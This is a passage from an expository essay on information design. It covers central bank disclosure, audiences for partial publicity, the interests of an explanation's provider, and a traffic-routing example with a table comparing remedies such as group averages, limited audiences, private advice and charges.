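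These models usually measure welfare by travel times, forecasting errors or payoffs. They leave out the value of being able to check what a public body does. In *Can central banks talk too much*, an article for a general audience, Cornand and Heinemann concede that an independent central bank in a democracy has to be accountable, so it cannot withhold most important information from part of the public. That rules out their remedy for many of the announcements that move markets most.

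Fair access is also a problem, as it was for the outsiders in the contest. Trabelsi reports the same concern from an earlier experiment on partial publicity, which put uninformed participants at a disadvantage. Insiders also have a reason to lobby to keep their advantage. Cornand and Heinemann find that when the signal is more precise than private information, agents who are sure to receive it want a smaller audience than is best for society. They expect that banks with close ties to the central bank might press it to disclose less.

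The planner may also have aims of its own. Weller distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. When a shopping site explains why it recommends a product, the customer is the audience, but the site benefits if the explanation leads to a sale. Even if the explanation is accurate, the site may have picked it from many because it sells best. People can also accept explanations that tell them almost nothing. In a 1978 experiment that Weller describes, researchers asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason, 94% when they said they were in a rush, and 93% when they said only that they had to make copies.

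A navigation app advises drivers, but it could serve the interests of the company that runs it or a business that pays for passing traffic. Suppose shops on the back road pay the planner in the two-road example to send customers their way. The planner could raise the back road's average share of traffic from 50% to about 60% before drivers had any reason to disobey, even if they knew the new rule. The average trip would lengthen only from 37.5 to 37.9 minutes, which no driver would notice. An auditor with records of the accidents and recommendations could detect the change, because the app would send about 35% of drivers to the back road on clear days instead of 25%. Private advice therefore needs outside inspection more than a public announcement does, since anyone can check an announcement against actual road conditions.

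### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What the designer must know | Whom others must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | How much each agent's action affects every other agent, and that agents won't work out the individual figures | The authority that sees all the actions |
| Limited audience | How precise the public and private signals are, and how much agents want to match one another | Whoever chooses the recipients, and the recipients not to spread the news |
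| Private advice | The state of the system each day, and what agents would do after any message | The adviser, to follow its stated rule |
| Charges | How much harm each extra unit of activity does to others | Whoever sets the charge and returns the revenue |

Charges seem the best choice where an authority can measure the harm and collect payment. They work even when everyone is fully informed, so a leak can't undo them, and agents can check the published facts. They are of little use across borders or among anonymous software agents that nobody can bill, and drivers who can't afford a toll may reasonably object to it.

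The other three remedies depend on agents not knowing something, so they weaken as agents learn, compare messages or buy the missing information elsewhere. They also require the designer to know a lot about the agents. Ui shows that, for firms that compete by choosing quantities, the best policy depends on what the policymaker knows. A policymaker who knows what market research costs the firms may find that total profits are highest with no public information, but one who doesn't know this cost and judges each policy by its worst case should disclose everything.
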